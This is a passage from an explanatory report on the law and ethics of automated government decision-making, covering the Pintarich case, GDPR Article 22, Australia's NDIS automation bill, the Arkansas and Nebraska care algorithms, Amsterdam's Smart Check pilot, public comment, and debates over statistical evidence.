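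*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 tax case, shows what can happen without such a clause. A tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter telling Pintarich that a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest, would settle his debt. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it. The Full Court of the Federal Court agreed by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but no officer had reached the conclusion in it, so the tax office had made no decision and was not bound.

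Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies handed whole decisions to machines, and that an agency should not be free to disown what its own system had sent out. His view looks fairer to the person who receives the letter. In this case, requiring human thought meant that the tax office was not bound by its own letter, although such a test might seem to protect people from machines. The test also creates a risk for agencies, because if one automates without authority, what its system produces may not legally count as a decision.

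### Solely automated decisions in the EU and Britain

European data protection law instead restricts automation according to how much a human contributes to the decision, regardless of whether it involves arithmetic or judgment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefit agency will normally need the last exception, so its authority to automate again depends on its statute.

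Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) point out in *The Inscrutable Code?* that a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions can exclude a decision with minimal human involvement, even if the person had no feasible way to affect the outcome. Their wider definition also covers software that offers an official a set of options or recommends a single result.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score estimating how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the lender rejected the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either firm, since the lender could not explain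 the score and Article 22 would not cover the credit agency.

After this ruling, an agency cannot assume that Article 22 doesn't apply to its model just because an officer signs the decision. If officers raised a debt almost every time the invented agency's model gave a high risk score, the score might well count as the decision. A score that only determines whose payslips an officer checks first is less like the one in the ruling, because the officer then decides based on the payslips. SCHUFA was about a private loan, and it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to triage by public bodies.

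In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are lawful. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The changes would mainly help lenders and other businesses. A benefit agency would still need a law that authorises its system. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

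Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser provisions, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person affected and let them make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so it would cover many decisions about disability benefits but few about the invented income benefit. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In principle, that means a token signature is not enough, but the Act leaves open what a meaningful contribution is.

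The British change lifted a restriction on data use but gave no agency a new power. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 has long let a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

### Australia's disability insurance law

An Australian bill goes further than any of these laws by expressly allowing computers to exercise judgment. The government introduced it in May 2026, mainly to slow the growth in costs of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). One part of the bill lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs for "evaluative determinations",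 a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind.

According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the bill itself allows automation under four provisions, one on the contents of older support plans and three on claims and payments. The minister may add others through an instrument that Parliament can disallow. The chief executive must then authorise each use in writing and, for any evaluative determination, publish a "standard operating procedure" that lists circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no. A program must be able to detect these circumstances objectively, and a case that fits none of them goes to a person. The law treats the program's result as the chief executive's own, and he or she may replace a result that is not "correct or preferable".

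In one example in the memorandum, a program could approve a claim for a cheap piece of equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and matches the person's plan. This closely follows advice from the drafting office (OPC, 2025), which had suggested that agencies might need procedures listing when the usual decision-maker would always or never be satisfied. The office also told agencies to get legal advice first on whether automating such decisions was lawful or appropriate.

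The government's best argument is that the agency processes about 660,000 claims a day. Checking them by hand at one minute each would take 11,000 hours, a full day's work for nearly 1,500 officers. The broad wording also has an innocent explanation. Australian statutes often make an action depend on whether an official "is satisfied" of something, even a simple fact such as a date. For example, the agency may not pay an NDIS claim unless the chief executive is satisfied that it arrived on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, and after *Pintarich* a cautious drafter would not want to leave doubt about whether a program can have one.

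That explains why the bill mentions states of mind, but not why it needs to mention discretion. Brennan and colleagues, including Edward Santow, a former national human rights commissioner, told the Senate's inquiry that such explicit authority was, to their knowledge, unprecedented in Australian law. They wanted a general rule against automating discretion and evaluative judgment, with an exception where the result clearly benefits the person. They also wanted to remove the minister's power to add provisions, which could in theory extend automation to the whole scheme. Parliament can disallow the minister's list but not the chief executive's procedures, which contain most of the detail.

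Older clauses may be just as broad in practice as the NDIS bill, although the bill's wording can fairly be called unprecedented. Section 6A of the social security law covers any purpose for which the department head may make decisions, and it requires neither a published procedure nor an objective test. An official who wanted to automate a discretionary decision would therefore face fewer written restrictions under section 6A than under the NDIS bill.

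The critics' objection to automated refusals is stronger. They complained that every example then in the government's memorandum was a rejected claim. The August version includes the equipment approval, but the government still plans to use programs to reject claims that exceed a person's funding or arrive late. From 1 December 2026, the bill cuts the time limit for claims from two years after the support to 90 days. A program can check whether a claim meets that limit, but the chief executive may accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances. Somebody who spent three months in hospital and claims on day 95 is late but may still be entitled to the money. A procedure that always refused late claims would abolish this exception. To keep it, the claim form needs a space to explain why the claim is late, and a person has to read the explanation.

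Santow and Sacher also warned, in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), that software could decide a person's support needs. The government describes a much narrower purpose for the provision on older plans, which is to sort supports into consistent groups. Yet the bill allows automation under the whole provision. The requirement for objective circumstances is what keeps a program from deciding harder questions, and the chief executive, whose agency wants the automation, must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective.

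The office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, finalised 1,733 complaints about the NDIS agency in 2024–25, the second-highest number for any federal body. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Anderson (2026) welcomed the safeguards and did not oppose the power to automate decisions, but he warned that legislation alone could not guarantee fair administration. He thought automation inappropriate if it would break the law, make decisions less accurate or significantly undermine public confidence. He added that an agency must run a lawful system from the start, even if it replaces wrong results later.

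The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what he or she could validly do, but the program's decisions remain valid even if the chief executive fails to do so. The government argued that doubt about thousands of decisions a day could disrupt people's support. The memorandum describes no similar protection for decisions that break the rules on standard operating procedures, so a court could perhaps still strike down a refusal that fell outside the listed circumstances. If so, the procedure is the strongest legal control in the scheme. Critics feared that automation would restrict appeals, which the government denied.

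### What Parliament enacted

The automation power remained almost unchanged. On 1 July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish certain automation arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). This gives people a week to read the arrangements, but the agency has no duty to consider their views. People with Disability Australia protested in *PWDA slams Senate Committee’s Recommendation to Pass NDIS Bill* (2026) that the Senate committee heard from more than 4,500 people and organisations and made only one recommendation, that the bill proceed. The government's final changes, on 18 August, dealt with fraud, debts and access to the scheme. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment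 (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none on automation.

Parliament passed the bill the next day, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation's entry for the main statute, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2013), now lists the bill as an Act. The automation part was due to start on the seventh day after royal assent, so the power should already be in force. It permits but does not require automation, and each evaluative use must still go through its own procedure first.

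### A general law for Australia

The NDIS Act covers one agency. The royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful automated debt scheme, recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for all automated government services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024 and had published no conclusions by May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues. In July the government gave the Attorney-General the lead in developing the framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Meanwhile, agencies have acquired their powers to automate one statute at a time, and the eventual framework will have to fit around those powers or replace them.

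Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would set one standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate, keep human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and offer a right to fast review. The NDIS Act mostly relies on the chief executive to define in advance which cases are safe to automate, whereas Chaney's bill would let people reach a human when the stakes are high, regardless of whether the agency considered the decision objective.

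Chaney, who does not oppose automation, told parliament that it could process routine, rules-based decisions faster and more consistently than a person alone, in a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). She also cited her own survey, in which more than 80 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, though the respondents may not represent the country. The government holds a majority in the House, so her bill cannot pass without its support.

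From 10 December 2026, organisations under the federal Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that could significantly affect someone, according to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026). iTnews reported that the information commissioner's office had checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

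## Public participation in designing and adopting the system

A statute that lets an agency automate decisions usually leaves most of the design to the agency and its suppliers. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, pays for help at home for elderly and disabled people. Each state designs its own rules and systems for deciding who qualifies, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*. The same person could qualify in one state but not in another because of design choices that few voters have heard of.

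### Which design choices are policy

A design choice is a matter of policy if it changes who gains or loses and people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it. Choosing the model's target meets both conditions, unlike choosing which server to rent. The invented agency could use its payroll data to look for recipients who under-reported their earnings or recipients it has underpaid. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its welfare software, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied.

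Inputs and weights raise similar questions. The number of addresses a person has had may help to predict errors, but using it means more checks on people who have had to move often. In a hand-built points system, an official decides how much each input counts. A statistical model learns most of its weights from past cases, though designers can make some cases count for more than others. Levy and colleagues see an advantage in having to spell out these choices, because doing so can turn a vague policy into a specific one that people can debate, provided they get to see it.

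The choice of the risk score above which a recipient is investigated may not be purely technical. Suppose 5,000 of the invented benefit's 100,000 recipients have under-reported their earnings. Suppose also that 20,000 recipients have more than one job, which makes their payroll records harder to match.

| | Threshold of 0.7 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients investigated | 4,000 | 12,000 |
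| Under-reporters found | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Under-reporters missed | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| People investigated who reported correctly | 2,000 | 8,500 |
| Of these, people with more than one job | 800 | 5,100 |

If the agency lowers the threshold, it finds 1,500 more under-reporters but needlessly investigates 6,500 more people, over four for each extra discovery. Most of those 6,500 people have more than one job. The share of people with more than one job who are needlessly investigated rises from 4 percent to about 26 percent, while for everyone else it rises from 1.5 percent to about 4 percent. Testing can produce these numbers, but it can't determine whether the extra discoveries are worth the extra investigations. A data scientist who picks a threshold of 0.5 because it gives the best accuracy score makes that decision without anyone having considered the question.

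### Notice and comment on an algorithm

Anyone may take part in notice and comment once the agency has published a draft, and the agency must answer significant objections or risk a court setting the rule aside. None of the other methods described below puts as strong a duty on the agency to respond. However, the federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about benefits from the procedure, and in 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services dropped its 1971 policy of following it anyway. State laws vary, and an agency can avoid the procedure by treating its algorithm as an internal tool. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls the result "invisible policymaking" and argues that some design choices may need formal rulemaking.

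A lawsuit in Nebraska illustrates how an unpublished rule can make an individual hearing ineffective. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) concerns a disabled man whose annual care budget fell from about $194,000 to $126,000 under an assessment tool called interRAI. At his hearing he pointed out wrongly scored answers, including some about his health conditions and medications. The state upheld the cut because he had not shown that correcting any answer would affect his funding. According to the petition, the regulations do not give the scoring method, so he probably could not have shown this. Nebraska law requires a public hearing before an agency adopts a standard of general application, but not before it issues guidance to its own staff. The petition argues that the scoring method required a public hearing. In August 2026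 the state hired a consultant to review the tool (Dunker, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*, 2026). It then announced that it would invite proposals from vendors (Adams, *Nebraska DHHS announces a Request for Proposals in light of concerns*, 2026).

An agency may be unable to publish a readable rule when a learning algorithm produced the formula, but officials can still explain many aspects of the tool's design, function and use. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) concludes that this information can do much of what explanations have traditionally done in rulemaking. She notes that the debate about explaining such tools has focused on the people they are used to judge, and argues that explanation matters just as much while an agency is designing one. For the invented benefit, the agency could publish the target, the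 inputs, the threshold and the test results, and people could dispute all of them without reading the formula.

Strandburg accepts that inscrutability still makes it harder to tell whether a model's criteria will suit unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to understand each other. Public comment can help with unusual cases, because the people in those situations know about them. A recipient whose employer pays every four weeks could have told the invented agency what was wrong with counting earnings by pay date.

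### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas used its home-care algorithm for more than two years before a court stopped it because of how the state had announced it. The algorithm sorted about 8,800 people into groups by their diagnoses and answers to questions about their needs. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who brought the case, said most people went from about eight hours of help a day to about five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

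Individual appeals rarely succeeded. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a state legislator cited 281 appeals over two years, of which 9 had succeeded. Appeals could not change the formula itself. A disability lawyer explained that people could win only by showing that the notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. One patient lost even though doctors had testified that the patient would probably die without more hours of care.

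Seven recipients challenged the rule itself in January 2017. They alleged that it had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled in their favour. State law required 30 days' public notice and a chance to comment. Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that the department's notice left out the switch to a formula for setting people's hours, and that officials wrote to participants promising "the same services" as before. The judge barred the department from using the formula on anyone in the state until it had properly adopted a rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

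Within days, the department got legislators to approve an emergency rule, which needed no public notice. Griffen called this a "manufactured emergency", suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The state Supreme Court later reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two, holding that the emergency rule had satisfied his order.

Meanwhile the department went through the full procedure, with five public hearings. Disabled people then testified to two legislative committees, which recommended against the rule. Josh Miller, a legislator who was in the programme, said the formula had cut his hours. A different panel approved the rule the following week, although its chairman told attendees that, because of their "intense pressure", this was not the system legislators wanted. In October the judge lifted his ban and the formula came back into use.

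The ruling gave people a hearing but let the state adopt the same formula afterwards. The department replaced the formula in January 2019, but it had started work on the replacement before the committees met, and the effect of the testimony is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits. The new method was not clearly better for recipients. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that 30 percent of the people on the programme were found ineligible for any care under the new method.

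### Impact assessments and registers

Canada's procedure starts earlier than the American one but requires less of the agency. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, amended in 2025, makes federal departments complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, during design and again before launch. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. Departments must publish the results, but the directive has no equivalent of notice and comment.

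In the assessment, consultation is mainly a way to earn mitigation points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points may reduce the system's impact score by 15 percent. A score of 54 out of 100, for example, becomes about 46, which moves the system from the third level to the second. Because the consultation points are given for having consulted people, a department could in principle earn them and then reject everything it heard.

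A public register entry usually comes later still. Amsterdam submitted its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, to the Dutch register in the spring of 2023, when the model was nearly ready for use. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model's purpose, its data sources, the staff who check its results and an email address. Anyone can read the entry, but the city has no duty to answer people who write in. The entry omits the threshold and error rates. It marks the model as out of use without explaining why the city abandoned it, and still includes the claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and chooses cases better than staff do.

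### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation. Officials could then ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. City staff chose a type of model that people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and past benefits, to calculate a score, and anyone who scored above 0.56 was sent for further checks.

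In autumn 2021 the team presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected that using age was discriminatory, that the city had no democratic control over such algorithms, and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued with the project but removed age and some other variables, according to its project page on openresearch.amsterdam. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that elected city councillors heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

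The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
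| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last, since flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. City staff chose to equalise the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but the Participation Council and the elected councillors might reasonably have expected a say in it.

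When the team tried the first model on recent applications, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The team reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more weight to Western applicants whose cases had. The model's gap between the two groups nearly vanished.

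The bias returned in the opposite direction in the live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging applications was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of recipients.

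The city gives a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, where it says that the model appeared to beat the old method and reduce false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It may well be right about the bias analysis. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 percent gap would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the old screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. To provide a comparison, Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose reserving a random set of cases for people to decide without the tool.

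Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model would avoid unwanted discrimination, a condition the city had set. The project had cost roughly €500,000. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. The Participation Council's advice had changed the model's variables, but the project ended because of the test results and the city's condition. A pilot like this involves applicants who never chose to take part, so an agency should set and publish its stopping conditions before it starts.

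### When a model changes after adoption

A model may change soon after it has gone through full public comment. Caputo proposes requiring fresh procedure after some updates, based on what he calls a "material-model-change trigger". He would also have agencies keep a dossier that records each version of a system with its purpose and test results. The invented agency could apply the trigger by running the old and new versions on the same past cases. A security patch that changed no scores would not need public comment, but retraining that led the agency to investigate 3,000 more people with several jobs would need it, because that would be a change in policy.

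The trigger would have to cover settings as well as models, since lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 doesn't change the model. It would still miss some changes. Smart Check's errors shifted between its last test and its pilot, apparently without further retraining, so an agency also needs to monitor results. If every material change required months of procedure, officials might leave a known fault unfixed. An agency that discovers it is underpaying people should be able to correct the error at once and take comments afterwards.

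### AI in the comment process

Software can also distort public comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal had generated 7.7 million. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid. They made up more than half of the total, and people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments, even though the model wrote far less well than today's models do.

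Large numbers of fake comments matter less than they might seem to, because notice and comment is not a vote and a million copies of an argument are worth no more than one. A comment that describes an invented experience does more harm, since an agency might treat it as evidence. Checking whether AI wrote a comment is a poor way to detect invented experiences, because a recipient with little time or English may use a chatbot to describe a real problem, and the agency should want to read the result. The agency would do better to contact a sample of commenters and check that they exist and stand by what they sent.

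Agencies can use language models to sort large numbers of comments. Corcoran (2023) assesses this practice against four purposes of the comment procedure: accuracy, accountability and judicial review, democratic legitimacy, and "the right to be taken seriously". Sorting involves a trade-off between the practical purposes and legitimacy, much as cost-benefit analysis does. It can also fail on accuracy. If 20,000 people tell the invented agency that its cuts are cruel and one payroll clerk explains the pay-date problem, a summary organised by how often each point comes up could leave out the clerk's comment, the most useful one. The agency could test for this by adding a few similar comments and checking whether the software flags them.

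More recent evidence concerns agencies that use AI to review and write rules. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, officials used a tool called SweetREX in 2025 to review more than a thousand sections of US housing regulations, and reportedly to write all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff who disagreed with the tool had to justify their disagreement in writing. If that account is right, the tool's answer stood unless somebody argued against it, which is very different from officials considering what the public has told them. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning was arbitrary, and *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, examines how machine learning may complicate that review.

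### Whether participation is worth the trouble

Participation takes time, and delay can hurt the people it is meant to protect. During the Arkansas ban, the department said it had no approved way to award hours to new people. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 people were waiting, and some had gone into institutions. Luke Mattingly, who ran a local agency for older people and disliked the formula, said 30 hours of care "still goes a long way" for someone who has none. But a state official said ordinary rulemaking takes 90 to 100 days, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). If the state had gone through that process in 2015, while nurses were still allocating hours, nobody would have had to wait for care because of it.

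The people who take part may also be unrepresentative. Amsterdam's Participation Council had at most 15 members, while the city had about 35,000 welfare recipients. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. An unrepresentative council is a serious problem if its job is to measure opinion, but less so if its job is to find faults. Panels also tend to attract current recipients and miss people still waiting for help. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that Nebraska's new tool cut funding for nearly 600 people, while 717 more gained access to services during a wider push to clear a backlog. A panel drawn only from existing recipients would have heard much more about the cuts than about the people who gained access. Agencies can correct for this by recruiting from waiting lists.

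The criticism that participation is symbolic is harder to answer. Amsterdam asked its Participation Council for advice on Smart Check and went ahead after being told to stop. By 2024 the Participation Council no longer existed. Australian officials also did not follow the advice of a group they had brought in to help design an aged-care system. Giving such panels a veto would go too far, because elected officials also answer to taxpayers and to people whom no panel represents. A more modest remedy would be to require officials to reply in writing, with reasons, before launch. To answer the objection that Smart Check was disproportionate, Amsterdam would have had to state how many needless investigations it would accept for each unlawful application it found.

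## Whether statistics about a group can justify a decision about a person

After an agency has consulted the public about a risk score, it must still decide what it may do to a person with a high score. Lawyers and philosophers argued about whether to judge people by statistics long before agencies used software, and their standard example is set in a prison.

Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. A prosecutor charges one of them at random. The probability that he is guilty is 99 percent, yet most people would refuse to convict him. Many of them would convict on the word of an eyewitness, although eyewitnesses are wrong far more than 1 percent of the time.

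The legal source of the puzzle is *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1945. A driver said a bus had forced her into a parked car at night, and she sued the company that ran the bus line on that street. She could not identify the bus, and other buses could also use the street. Enoch and Fisher report in *Statistical Evidence* that the court refused to rest liability solely on "mathematical chances". Scholars later turned the case into an example in which the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in town. Most people think this figure is not enough to make the company pay, but they would accept a witness who is right 70 percent of the time and says the bus was blue, even though the risk of error is the same.

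Courts have not been consistent. Enoch and Fisher contrast *Smith* with a Michigan case in which a truck with a Hertz logo caused an accident. Hertz owned 90 percent of the yellow trucks with that logo, and the appeal court presumed that it owned this one.

Individual evidence is tied to what a particular person did, earned or needs, but philosophers disagree about what that tie is. Suppose a model gives the café worker claiming the invented benefit a fraud score of 0.9. The worker is under 30, has two jobs and has had three addresses in two years, and 90 percent of past recipients with those details had under-reported their earnings. If that is all the agency knows, the worker is in much the same position as the prisoner.

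### What separates a witness from a statistic

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, proposed in 1986 that the evidence must be causally connected to the person's act. A witness says that the prisoner hit the guard because she saw him do it, so his act produced the evidence. Chiao (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that the number of attackers also has a causal connection to the prisoner. If he joined in, he is one of the 99 attackers, and there would have been 98 without him. Thomson required the causal connection to be "appropriate", so her account works only if someone can explain why this connection is not appropriate.

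Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) argue in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that, in practice, a court would have to know whether the prisoner was guilty before it could classify the evidence against him. If the witness is mistaken, his guilt did not cause her testimony, so the testimony does not count as individual evidence.

The causal test still works quite well on the fraud score. Under-reporting earnings does not cause anyone to be under 30 or to move house. The employer created the payroll record, however, because it paid the worker $400. An agency could use the test to sort the inputs to a single model.

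In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, called sensitivity. Evidence passes if it would probably have been different had the person been innocent. The witness would probably not have accused an innocent prisoner, but the odds against him would have been almost the same. They compared this with a lottery. Someone who holds one ticket among millions can be nearly certain that it lost, but most people would say that the holder does not *know* this until they see the result in the newspaper. That seems right even if a misprint is as likely as the ticket winning, because if the ticket had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed a different result.

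Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argued that courts should not pursue knowledge for its own sake. They asked whether people would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people, and thought the second was the obvious choice. Their own objection to statistics concerns incentives. If a court will convict every prisoner who was in the yard, a prisoner there gains nothing by staying out of the attack.

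The worker's score fails the sensitivity test. Had the worker reported every dollar, they would still have two jobs and three addresses, and the model would still have produced 0.9. If the agency raised debts based on such scores, honest reporting would not protect anyone with those details. Chiao doubts that incentives matter so much, since many people don't know how courts use evidence and most obey the law for moral and social reasons too. That is a good reply about assault, but it is less convincing about a benefit whose recipients must make the effort to report their earnings accurately every fortnight.

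The philosopher Renée Jorgensen has written two accounts of the problem. In the first, *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, published under the name Bolinger, she asks when it is rational to close an inquiry, meaning to stop looking for evidence and stop allowing for the possibility of being wrong. She argues that this is rational only if new evidence is unlikely to change the estimate much and the remaining doubt is too small to affect what one should do, given how bad a mistake would be.

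Statistics about a group often fail both conditions. One new fact about the prisoner could overturn the estimate. A policy of convicting on group membership also repeatedly exposes the same people to the risk of error. This is especially unfair if they can't leave the group or should be free to belong to it, as with a religion. By contrast, someone who freely makes a false confession has less reason to complain, because they supplied the misleading evidence.

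A single payslip could overturn the worker's score of 0.9, so the agency should not treat the question as settled. It may still use the score to decide whose payslips to check, because that keeps the question open. Bolinger does not claim that statistics are fundamentally flawed, and on this account an agency could act on an estimate if it were stable and a mistake would do little harm.

### The right to be treated as an individual

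People who object to risk scores often say they have a right to be treated as individuals. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, argued in 2011 that this cannot be a right against the use of statistics. In his view, a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. An agency that scored the café worker and ignored the payslips would violate the right, and an agency that refused to consider a useful statistic might violate it too.

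Benjamin Eidelson, an American legal scholar, bases the right on autonomy. He argues that respecting people requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not judging them as if they could not choose for themselves. On this view, the agency should consider the worker's history of accurate reports, even if age and address predict errors slightly better.

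Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the rule of law. Wrongdoing by some members of a group does not justify imposing extra costs on the others. The state may use a fact about people to predict crime only under three conditions:

1. People can control whether the fact is true of them.
2. They can find out that the state uses it.
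3. If it brings burdens they can't avoid, the same people gain enough from its use to outweigh them.

Being in the yard fails the first condition if prisoners cannot leave when they like. Age also fails it, and the number of addresses fails it in practice because people with little money often have to move. The worker could give up the second job, but nobody should have to do that to avoid suspicion. A history of late reports would pass.

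Agencies often want to keep such factors secret so that cheats cannot avoid them. Jorgensen replies that avoidance does harm only when people can easily change the factor without changing the conduct it is supposed to indicate. If late reports raise the score, publishing that fact will encourage people to report on time, which is what the agency wants.

Jorgensen is more willing to allow predictions of financial fraud, mainly because the people who commit it tend to be well off and extra scrutiny does them little harm. An agency cannot use that argument to justify scoring benefit recipients, who have low incomes.

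*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) starts from the fact that every model is wrong about somebody. One cause is missing information. If a model lacks the information that an employer pays every four weeks, it will treat that employer's staff like everyone else. Decision-makers can't just look for the exceptions, because if they could identify them, they would correct the model. Cen and Raghavan argue that decision-makers must instead take as much care to rule out an exception as the possible harm requires. A quick check may be enough when little is at stake, but when the harm would be serious, they should presume that the person is an exception until they have good reason to think otherwise.

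Cen and Raghavan think this rule matters more for software than for human decision-makers, because software repeats its mistakes. If one employer misjudges an applicant, the applicant can try others, but a hiring program that many employers use can reject the same person at all of them. Benefit recipients are in a worse position because they can apply to only one agency.

### The case for relying on statistics

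Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations. A court believes a witness because people with a clear view usually identify others correctly, and an officer accepts a payslip because employers' records are usually right. Chiao makes the same point about bail. A judge who considers an arrested person's demeanour, drug use and lack of steady work is predicting from how other people have behaved, just as an algorithm does, and the main difference is that somebody has tested the algorithm's generalisations.

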